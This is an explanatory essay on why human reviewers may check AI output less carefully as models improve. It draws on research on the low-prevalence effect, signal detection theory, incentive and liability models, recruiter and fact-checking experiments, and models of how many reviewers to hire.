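When targets become very rare, the miss rate can rise so much that the number of misses doesn't fall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of trials from a game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If one item appeared in 1% of 100,000 bags and another in 0.15%, players with those detection rates would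 miss 80 of the first and about 110 of the second. This comparison is rough because the two groups contained different items, some of which may have been harder to see.

The game also suggests that the frequency of each *kind* of error matters. Mitroff notes that about one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, but a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. An AI model with an error rate of 2% might invent a legal citation in only one document in 2,000. A reviewer who still finds ordinary mistakes every day could have almost stopped looking for invented citations.

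When targets become rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to give up sooner when they haven't found one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people typically raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer targets, which is what a stricter standard would produce. Some misses are hasty responses. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, so low prevalence may cause fewer misses where reviewers can revise their answers.

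Rarity can also have the opposite effect. As clear examples of a target disappear, people widen their idea of what counts as one, which psychologists call *prevalence-induced concept change*. A reviewer who sees fewer serious errors might therefore begin flagging trivial ones. Cox's work and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), both examine how feedback affects these shifts. This matters for AI review because reviewers often learn about an error they missed months later, if at all.

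### How far should a reviewer's standard shift?

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, shows how much of this change a perfectly rational reviewer would make. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion of each output can be measured as a score. Scores for correct outputs follow a bell curve centered on 0, and scores for wrong outputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centers, 2, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*. The curves overlap, so some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

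The reviewer rejects every output whose score is above a cutoff, the *criterion*. A low criterion catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. If a missed error and a false alarm cost the same, the reviewer should reject an output only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. For an error rate *p* and a sensitivity of 2, the best criterion is

*c* = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

At an error rate of 10%, the cutoff *c* is about 2.10, and the reviewer catches the 46% of wrong outputs that score above it. At 2%, *c* rises to about 2.95 and the reviewer catches 17%. The reviewer's eyesight and knowledge have not changed, but a moderately suspicious output is now much more likely to be a false alarm.

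In 10,000 outputs, the old model makes 1,000 errors, and the reviewer misses about 540. The new model makes 200, and the reviewer misses 166. If the reviewer had kept the old criterion, they would have missed only 108. The change in criterion therefore offsets about 13% of the expected reduction in missed errors.

Under these assumptions, the shift is also the right choice because it reduces total mistakes. With the old criterion, the reviewer would miss 108 of the new model's errors and wrongly reject 176 correct outputs, making 284 mistakes. With the new one, the reviewer misses 166 errors and wrongly rejects 16 correct outputs, making about 181 mistakes (the total differs slightly because of rounding). That is only about 19 fewer than the 200 mistakes that would result from approving everything.

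But an escaped error often costs far more than a false alarm. If it costs *k* times as much, the best criterion becomes 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/(*kp*)), and the offset grows quickly with *k*:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Catch rate, old to new model | Escaped errors per 10,000, old to new model | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% to 17% | 539 to 166 | 13% |
| 10 | 85% to 58% | 146 to 84 | 47% |
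| 50 | 97% to 84% | 32 to 31 | 98% |
| 100 | 99% to 91% | 14 to 17 | 134% |

In the last row, a rational reviewer lets through *more* errors with the better model, because wrongly rejected outputs fall from about 5,200 to 2,500 and the total cost goes down. With the old model, the reviewer rejected more than half of all correct outputs to catch nearly every error, which is no longer justified once errors are rarer. An organization that cares about the number of escaped errors, and not only the total cost, would have to tell its reviewers to keep the stricter check.

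The model leaves out reviewers' tendency to stop searching early, which would reduce their sensitivity as well as change their criterion. If hurried reading lowered sensitivity from 2 to 1.5 in the equal-cost case, reviewers using the best criterion would catch only about 3% of the new AI model's errors and miss 193 out of 200. Real reviewers also don't know the exact error rate, and may shift their criterion too far or not far enough.

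### When looking less often is reasonable

If the best criterion changes with the error rate, the best frequency of checking might change too. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that it can be optimal to check a reliable system infrequently, so missing a failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their objection that to call behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several instruments to watch has to neglect something, and it makes sense to neglect the instrument that rarely shows anything new.

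Models of how people supervise machines often assume that people decide what information to look at by weighing how useful they expect it to be against the effort of getting it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes such models.

Suppose a machine fails at random, and each failure does damage every minute until an operator checks the machine and fixes it. Checking more often shortens failures but takes more of the operator's time. The interval that minimizes the combined loss from damage and time spent checking is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate. If failures become five times rarer, the best interval grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so an ideal operator who used to check every four minutes should now check about every nine. Failures then run unnoticed for 45% as much total time as before,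 rather than the 20% that unchanged checking would give, so even an ideal operator offsets about 31% of the gain. An operator who checked only every 20 minutes would offset all of it.

In this example, an operator who goes from checking every four minutes to every nine is managing attention well, while one who goes to every 20 is complacent. Both check less often, and either might miss a given failure. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how often each operator checked and how often they should have checked, as well as whether they noticed the failure.

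*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted this for a flight simulation with one automated task. It calculated the most efficient way to divide attention and applied the calculation to results from an earlier experiment. In that task, unlike the example above, the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's best strategy, which suggests a real failing. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so the paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor monitoring.

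Other evidence would help distinguish complacency from optimal sampling. If researchers made missed failures more consequential, optimal samplers would look more often, while complacent people would change little. If the failure rate rose and people had a fair chance to notice, optimal samplers would go back to checking more often. Eye tracking could also show whether someone looked directly at a failure without noticing it. Infrequent looking cannot explain such a miss, although the low-prevalence effect might.

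For an organization, the distinction affects the choice of remedy more than it affects the number of errors that escape. If reviewers look too rarely because they misjudge the error rate, accurate figures could correct them. If they are already dividing their limited time as well as anyone could, telling them to be more vigilant would only make them neglect another task instead. The organization would have to give them more time or fewer things to watch.

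### Recent evidence on trust and reliability

In June 2026, *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported that some bank leaders had begun to worry that the same thing would happen with AI, and that "glazed-eyed workers" would miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Their concern doesn't show how many mistakes workers miss.

Recent experiments with simpler automated aids suggest that people don't always trust a system more as it improves. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* varied an aid's reliability over several blocks of a task and gave people immediate feedback on their performance. Their trust depended on how reliable the aid was at the start but did not follow later changes in its reliability, and it fell in both groups. Their performance did follow those changes. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, they may not relax as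 soon as a better version arrives, but they may also fail to become more careful when a new version is worse at their kind of work.

People can also trust a system too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an experiment on how reliability and task difficulty affect the use of automated aids, notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. One explanation is that they expect automation to be perfect, so they lose too much trust after seeing a few errors. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can leave people worse off than no aid. If a model starts below that level, early gains in accuracy could therefore improve the combined performance of person and model before the problem of rare failures becomes serious.

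Neither experiment used a modern AI model, whose failures may be harder to notice. In most laboratory tasks, people can see a failure directly, for example when a gauge leaves its normal range. A false statement in a fluent report looks like the true ones around it, so the reviewer may have to open the source or redo a calculation to find it. Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitored worst when the monitoring was demanding, which suggests that AI-written text could be harder to monitor than the simulated cockpits in which researchers first measured complacency.

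## Why reviewers put in less effort when the AI is more accurate

Economists treat checking less as a choice that even a fully alert reviewer can make, because a careful check may not seem worth the effort. When a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to find, the reviewer may benefit from checking less even when the employer loses by it.

### A reviewer who checks only doubtful cases

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter deciding whether to hire candidates who are either good or bad. An AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have the density *as*ᵃ⁻¹ and bad candidates' scores have the mirror image, *a*(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹, where *a* is the AI's precision. At *a* = 1, both kinds of candidate are equally likely to get any score, so the score is useless. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores bunch near 1 and bad candidates'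 scores near 0.

If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good, called the *posterior*, is

*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. Investigating a candidate always reveals the truth but takes effort that lowers the payoff by *C*, so it yields 1 − *C*. Following the AI takes no effort and has an expected payoff equal to the probability that the AI is right. The recruiter therefore investigates only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

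Suppose *C* is 0.1. At *a* = 2 the posterior equals the score, so the recruiter investigates everyone who scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of candidates. At *a* = 3 a score of 0.75 gives a posterior of 90%, so the recruiter investigates only those who score between 0.25 and 0.75, which is 41% of candidates.

| Precision *a* | AI alone correct | Cases checked | Catch rate | Joint error | Reviewer's payoff |
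|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% | 0.910 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 88% | 1.6% | 0.944 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 20% | 82% | 1.1% | 0.969 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 79% | 0.7% | 0.984 |

When *a* rises from 2 to 3, the AI makes half as many errors, but the share of wrong decisions rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. If the recruiter had kept catching 96% of the AI's errors, that share would have fallen to 0.5%, so the recruiter's changed behavior offsets more than 200% of the expected gain. By *a* = 5, the share of wrong decisions is lower than at the start, but changed behavior still offsets about 60% of the expected gain.

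The recruiter gains at every step. Between *a* = 2 and *a* = 3, the saved effort is worth about 0.039 per candidate to the recruiter, while the extra mistakes reduce that gain by about 0.006. The loss falls on whoever values accuracy more than the recruiter does. An employer who pays a fixed salary and saves nothing from the recruiter's reduced effort is worse off with any extra mistake. An employer who also benefits from the saved effort loses only if a mistake harms it more than seven times as much as it harms the recruiter. This is plausible if the recruiter risks a small bonus and the company risks a bad hire.

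Reviewers may also differ a great deal in how much they check. Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who choose how much to verify based on their own costs, and find that tiny differences in the ability to verify can lead to very different behavior. The same AI can make strong verifiers more valuable to an institution and others less valuable.

Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that a recruiter who investigates a candidate is always right. A useless AI then leads to the most accurate decisions, because the recruiter investigates everyone. This is the model's most striking result, and it depends on that assumption. Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension would survive without it. It does, but a better AI makes decisions noticeably worse only when reviewers are almost always right when they make an effort. If an investigation gives the right answer only 90% of the time, whatever the AI's score,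 the joint error is 10% with a useless AI, about 10.5% with a slightly informative one, 6.3% at *a* = 3 and 1.8% at *a* = 5.

Dell'Acqua's recruiter also checks either fully or not at all. In Lijo's model, reviewers can vary how much they check, and escaped errors stay level instead of rising. But when Lijo's AI reviewer was told the true error rate, it behaved more like the recruiter, switching between full checking and none.

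### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform to review 44 job applications each. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a math test. Recruiters had to pick candidates for interview on math ability alone, so each application had a correct answer. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

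The experiment randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications without it and eight with it, receiving feedback after each, and the results come from the remaining 32. Excluding 19 people who failed an attention check left 5,184 decisions. The table adds the paper's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

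| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The experiment's clearest result is that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent nearly 40% less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference arose mostly because the weaker AI made people work longer than they would have alone. Recruiters in all groups opened about the same number of further sections of an application, so those with the weaker AI seem to have thought longer about much the same information.

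The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision about one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones, recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

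Recruiters with the weaker AI improved no more during the main task than recruiters without AI, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that they improved as they learned to work with it. Their lead was 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. Experience mattered more than learning during the task. With the perfect AI, recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained 11 points and the others gained 17, because the experienced ones were more willing to overrule it.

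Popular accounts make the result sound firmer than it is. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls it "clear and striking" that people using the weaker AI outperformed people using the better one. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* goes further and claims that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none, although the table shows the high-quality AI group slightly ahead.

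Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objected to the size of the accuracy gap, which he put at about one point. He also objected that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording, rather than the quality of the AI, might explain why people behaved differently. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

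His third objection matters most in practice. On its own, the 85% accurate AI would have scored more than ten points higher than the recruiters who used it. They could have matched it by approving every recommendation unread, so overruling good advice lowered their accuracy far more than working less than the other group did. Even recruiters who read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overruled it in about 15% of cases.

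Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That conclusion suits tasks with a narrow goal and a correct answer for every case. It applies less well where applicants learn to game the algorithm or an interviewer knows something that isn't in the data, and the experiment didn't test either situation.

### Choosing a less reliable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows when an employer can do better by deliberately using a worse AI. The employer wants to choose the best of several projects. The AI identifies the employer's best project with probability *E*, with no effort from anyone. An employee can also search for a good project, but searching takes effort. Because their interests differ, the employee's favorite project is worth only a fraction α as much to the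 employer as the employer's own best project.

Suppose the AI has the final say, so the employer uses the employee's proposal only when the AI finds nothing. The employee's effort is then wasted whenever the AI succeeds. In the paper's simplest example, the employee finds a project with probability 1 − *E*, and the employer's payoff is

*E* + α(1 − *E*)²

The second term is the chance that the AI fails and the employee has found something, times what that is worth. If α is 0.8, an employer with no AI gets a payoff of 0.80. With an AI that succeeds 50% of the time, the payoff falls to 0.70 because the employee tries only half as hard. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time to bring the payoff back to 0.80. At 90%, the payoff is 0.91, and the employee contributes very little of it.

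Below a success rate of 37.5%, each improvement in this AI makes the employer worse off, so the employer would prefer a less reliable one. Athey and colleagues call a deliberately weakened system with the final say an "unreliable AI". The employer can also give the employee the final say, which makes searching more worthwhile. The employer may then benefit from an "antagonistic AI", whose choices the employee dislikes. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of a biased hiring manager who reads every application to argue against an unbiased AI's choices, which is extra work but doesn't serve the employer's goals.

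These results depend on people cutting their effort sharply as the AI improves. The paper proves that a better AI always benefits the employer if effort falls slowly enough, or if the employee's interests are far enough from the employer's. In the recruiter experiment, the time people spent did change a lot, but accuracy differed by only one point, which gives an employer little reason to pick the 75% AI. Weakening the AI also means losing some of its correct answers, so an employer would want to try other ways of motivating people first.

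### Paying for effort

Employers could instead pay reviewers for accuracy, but this becomes expensive as errors become rare. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and always catches any error, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct output. Checking improves the reviewer's chance of the bonus only when the AI was wrong, so to make checking worthwhile the bonus must be at least $10 if the AI errs 10% of the time, $50 at 2% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer pays this bonus on nearly every output, including all those the AI got right.

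The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it can lead firms to delay adopting a better AI, prefer a less reliable one, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes the result. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, then as the AI's error rate *p* falls, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More sophisticated bonus formulas slow this growth but can't stop it as long as pay depends only on the output's accuracy.

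One proposed way to keep reviewers checking carefully is to plant errors. If an employer inserts known errors into 2% of outputs and pays reviewers $50 for each one they catch, a careful check earns $1 on average, however accurate the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from ordinary outputs without checking.

AI can also raise the pay needed to motivate careful work by making passable work easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, consider an employer who sees whether the result is good but not how hard the worker tried. Suppose careful work takes 10 units of effort and always succeeds, while passable work takes 6 and succeeds 80% of the time. The payment for success must be worth at least 20 units of effort to the worker, because careful work takes 4 more units and raises the chance of being paid by only 20 percentage points. If AI reduces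 the effort to 9 and 3 units, the difference grows to 6 and the minimum payment rises to 30, even though both kinds of work are easier. The employer may then settle for passable work. This result depends on the assumption that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work.

Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't reliably improve it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites earlier research in which higher rewards reduced overreliance on AI, but its own experiment did not reproduce this. People who rated outputs without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with no accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that was not significant. With AI help, the bonus group did slightly worse, again not significantly. The raters may already have been trying as hard as they usefully could, in which case their errors came from limited skill or judgment.

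### Automating the confident cases

Another approach is to stop asking people to check cases where they add nothing. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 people in an online panel each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at a further $20.

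People put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements it gave a 100% probability than on those it gave 50%. Yet they also used its predictions too little. When the probability was above 69% or below 33%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

These two findings are compatible because people who checked quickly still formed an opinion and often trusted it too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. This overconfidence was strongest among people who had not consulted any outside source. The researchers estimate that removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's predictions their proper weight would have raised it by only 0.1. The reduced effort itself did little to worsen people's own judgments, except on statements that the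 AI rated as probably false.

In the second stage, new participants worked under five policies. The table gives four of them, along with the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
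| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The best policy automated every statement to which the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69% and sent the rest to people. It did better than both the AI alone and people who reviewed every statement with the AI's help. Most of the benefit came from dividing the work between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added 0.2 points, which could be chance.

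*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where an AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the 5.3-point gain was not significant, and people adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. An organization that sends uncertain cases to a reviewer may therefore do just as well if it doesn't show the reviewer the AI's answer.

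The fact-checking results also help explain why the reversal in Dell'Acqua's model may be uncommon. In that model, the recruiter is right 100% of the time when the AI leaves the probability at 89%, but only 91% of the time when it raises the probability to 91%, because the recruiter stops checking. Agarwal and colleagues found no such sudden drop in accuracy. People were right about 62% of the time when the AI's probability was 50%, and about 79% when it was 81%. With a pattern like this, more informative predictions improve joint accuracy even though people work less.

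The researchers used these responses to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly, 13 points more than GPT-4o. If people saw Sol's probabilities and decided every case, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, only 9 points above the estimate for GPT-4o on the same sample, because people's decisions would cancel part of the better model's advantage. The best policy would reach 86.7%, 0.3 points above Sol alone, and would send people 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%.

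These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o in 2024, and they assume that people would respond the same way to the same probability from Sol. Some of Sol's apparent errors come from the answer key. Of the 20 that the researchers examined, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

Selective automation depends on the AI's stated confidence being reliable, because nobody checks its confident mistakes. Under the best policy for Sol, well over half of the remaining errors would be in statements that no person saw. Every error counted equally in the experiment, so whether a person had seen the statement didn't affect the choice of policy. If a confident mistake could injure someone, the organization would have to set a much higher threshold for automation, and people would again have to check many cases in which the AI is nearly always right.

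## Model quality and oversight spending: substitutes or complements

If an employer hires fewer reviewers, more errors can get through even when each reviewer works as hard as before. A better model gives managers a sound reason to hire fewer, because each reviewer finds fewer errors for the same salary. But some improvements make an additional reviewer more valuable, so whether managers should hire more or fewer depends on what the new model changes.

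Let *H* be the expected harm from escaped errors, *q* model quality and *o* the amount of oversight. The value of a little more oversight is the harm it prevents, −∂*H*/∂*o*. Model quality and oversight are substitutes if this value falls as *q* rises (∂²*H*/∂*q*∂*o* > 0) and complements if it rises (∂²*H*/∂*q*∂*o* < 0).

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker studied a similar question about insurance in 1972, separating self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, restates their result that buying insurance is a substitute for making a loss smaller but can be a complement to making it less likely. The blog Healthcare Economist explains that insurance encourages care if the insurer can see that a customer takes care and charges less for it,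 but an insured customer has less reason to be careful if the insurer can't see it.

### How many reviewers to hire

Suppose a company's model makes *N* decisions a year with an error rate of *e*, and each escaped error costs *L*. The company employs *o* reviewers, who cost *c* each. Every additional reviewer catches the same share of the errors that the others would miss, so the share that escapes is exp(−*bo*), where *b* measures how effective a reviewer is. The manager chooses *o* to minimize the total cost:

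*NeL* exp(−*bo*) + *co*

A small increase in staff prevents *b* times the remaining loss and costs *c*, per reviewer added. The manager should keep hiring until the two are equal:

*b* × *NeL* exp(−*bo*) = *c*

The remaining loss, *NeL* exp(−*bo*), is therefore *c*/*b*, which doesn't depend on the error rate. Reaching that loss takes (1/*b*) ln(*bNeL*/*c*) reviewers, and a better model changes only this number.

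For example, suppose the model makes 100,000 decisions a year and each escaped error loses $1,000. A reviewer costs $100,000, and *b* is 0.5, so each reviewer catches 39% of the errors the others would miss. Fractions of a reviewer represent part-time work.

| | Model errors | Reviewers | Catch rate | Escaped errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 10% errors | 10,000 | 7.8 | 98% | 200 | $982,000 |
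| New model, 2% errors, same staff | 2,000 | 7.8 | 98% | 40 | $822,000 |
| New model, 2% errors, cheapest staffing | 2,000 | 4.6 | 90% | 200 | $661,000 |

Rational cost-cutting alone offsets the whole safety gain. The company saves $322,000 in wages, and 200 errors still escape, as many as before. If $1,000 covers all the harm an error does, the manager has made no mistake, because rehiring the dismissed reviewers would cost more than the errors they would catch.

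The full offset lasts until the error rate falls to 0.2%, when the company has no reviewers left to cut. Below that rate, every error escapes, but a better model again means fewer escaped errors. At 0.1%, for example, 100 escape.

The result also depends on each reviewer catching the same share of the remaining errors. The first reviewers may catch the easy errors and leave the hard ones. Suppose instead that the share escaping is (1 + *o*)⁻¹, so the first reviewer catches half of all errors, the second a third of the rest and the third a quarter of what remains. With the better model, the cheapest staffing falls from 9 reviewers to about 3.5, and escaped errors fall from 1,000 to 447. Keeping all 9 reviewers would have reduced escaped errors to 200, so cutting reviewers offsets only 31% of the possible reduction.

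In general, the remaining loss equals *c* divided by the share of remaining errors that the last reviewer catches. If that share is larger on a small team, as in the second example, a better model makes the company safer. If the share is smaller on a small team, perhaps because a larger team can specialize, the offset can exceed 100%.

Both examples hold the volume of work constant. As *Flow-by-Flow* points out, even motivated supervisors have limited capacity. If volume tripled and each reviewer became a third as effective at covering it, the company in the first example would hire 13.8 reviewers for the new model, and 600 errors would escape.

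### When the manager overestimates the model

If the new model's error rate is 2% but the manager believes it is 1%, the manager hires 3.2 reviewers and 400 errors escape, twice as many as with the old model. The number of escaped errors rises in proportion to the true error rate divided by the believed one, so underestimating the rate by one percentage point matters more for a better model. If the manager believes the rate is 19% when it is 20%, only 5% more errors escape.

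The company may not notice its mistake, because its total cost falls even though its safety gets worse. Including the damage from the extra errors, that cost is $722,000, which is more than the $661,000 it could have achieved but much less than the $982,000 it paid with the old model.

A manager who starts with the right error rate can also come to underestimate it by counting only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the true rate is 0.7%. The company should have 2.5 reviewers, who would catch 500 of the 700 errors. The next year's estimate is 0.5%, so the manager cuts the team, the smaller team catches fewer errors, and the estimate falls again. After six rounds the manager sees no reason to employ any reviewers, and all 700 errors escape. With these costs, the team shrinks to zero whenever the true error rate is below 0.8%. At 2%, the cuts stop when about 225 errors escape, slightly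 more than the 200 that would escape if the manager had accurate figures. Customers' complaints can stop the cuts if the manager counts them and they arrive soon enough.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives further reasons why such misjudgments may last: a model's performance varies between tasks, and new versions arrive before people have learned how good the old one was. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by the AI evaluation group METR, in which experienced developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The developers took 19% longer, but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment shows that experience doesn't always correct a mistaken belief.

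Qi and Wang model a worker with limited time who sets up a project, lets an AI attempt it and then reviews the result. They prove that a worker who overestimates the AI enough can achieve less with it than without it. Suppose setting up a project takes an hour, and an hour of review would correct 63% of failed attempts. Their formulas then give these results for 100 hours of work:

| | Projects | Successes | Failures |
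|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 | 32 | 15 |
| AI succeeds 29% of the time, and the worker knows it | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| Same AI, but the worker believes it succeeds 50% of the time | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The worker who overestimates the AI skips review entirely. But failures also increase when the worker's belief is correct, because finishing more projects makes up for the lower success rate. In this model, a failed project earns nothing but does no damage. So where failures do harm other people, accurate beliefs would protect the worker's output better than they would protect those people.

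### When others bear the loss

Suppose the manager knows the error rate but the company pays only a quarter of the damage, and customers bear the rest. The company hires 1.8 reviewers for the new model, and 800 errors escape. With the old model, it would have hired about 5 reviewers, and 800 errors would also have escaped. Paying only part of the damage therefore makes the company less safe with either model, but reduced review still offsets 100% of the upgrade's safety benefit. If the company pays the same share but the manager believes the new model's error rate is 1%, it hires less than half a reviewer, and 1,600 of the 2,000 errors escape.

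Making the company pay for all the damage would solve the first problem but not the second. Obidzinski and Oytana study both problems in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (2025), using a model of an AI maker and a user, such as a doctor. The AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and the doctor puts effort into working out whether treatment would help. In their model, the benefit a user expects from extra effort is proportional to the user's share of liability times the error rate the user believes the AI has. Effort therefore falls as the AI improves, and falls too far if the user overestimates the AI.

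If users judge the AI correctly, the best rule is to make them fully liable. They then put in enough effort, and the maker has the right incentive to improve the AI because users will pay less for one that exposes them to claims. If users overestimate the AI, full liability leaves their effort too low and can also distort the maker's investment. When users' confidence rises faster than the AI's actual accuracy, the maker spends too much on accuracy because users overvalue it.

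Moving some liability to the maker can sometimes help in that case. It gives the user less reason to make an effort, but it can also lead the maker to choose a less accurate AI, which makes the user work harder. A minimum accuracy standard wouldn't help, because accuracy is already too high. Obidzinski and Oytana's results suggest that the effect of liability on effort tends to matter more when the AI is very reliable, since a given overestimate is then larger relative to the true error rate.

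The results are theoretical and assume one maker, a fixed decision rule and effort that courts can't observe. A company's staffing is easier to observe than a doctor's concentration, so a regulator or insurer could require a certain number of reviewers, although it still wouldn't know how carefully they read. The law is also unsettled. The EU extended its product liability rules to software in October 2024, but in February 2025 it withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability.

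### When reviewers become more effective or more necessary

A model that flags its doubtful cases can make each reviewer more effective. *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative article on Bastani and Cachon's research, recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, because people can then check where it is likely to fail. If flagging doubled *b* to 1, the company would need only three reviewers for the new model, and 100 errors would escape instead of 200. In the same article, Cachon says he expects anything that makes inspection faster or easier to improve outcomes.

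This makes the company safer, but the model and its reviewers are still not complements, because the company still does best with a smaller team. Making reviewers more effective raises the value of adding another only when the existing team catches less than 63% of errors. For example, at an error rate of 0.15%, the company would have no reviewers, and 150 errors would escape. If flags quadrupled *b* to 2, a half-time reviewer would become worth hiring, and 50 errors would escape.

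Experiments give some reason to expect flags to help. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone, as Agarwal and colleagues also found. But a case that is hard for the AI may be hard for a person too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, even people who rejected a wrong AI suggestion on a low-confidence question answered correctly only 29% of the time.

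Flags also draw attention away from confident mistakes. If 10% of the new model's errors carry no flag and nobody checks unflagged cases, those 200 errors escape and reviewers miss another 100. That makes 300, compared with 200 when the model flags nothing. With these numbers, flags help only if they cover at least 95% of errors. Where the model's reliability on each task is unknown, the company has to learn which tasks to check. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) develops an algorithm that learns this while spending a fixed budget for human checks.

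A better model can also make careful review more expensive, as Yin and colleagues showed for pay based on accuracy. In the staffing model, 400 errors would escape if *c* doubled. In a simulation in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), raising the fixed cost of human supervision by two-thirds increased incidents by only 23–24%, while the staffing model would predict 67%. When the simulated incidents had the strongest tendency to cluster, people took control for longer and fewer incidents occurred than when that tendency was weakest.

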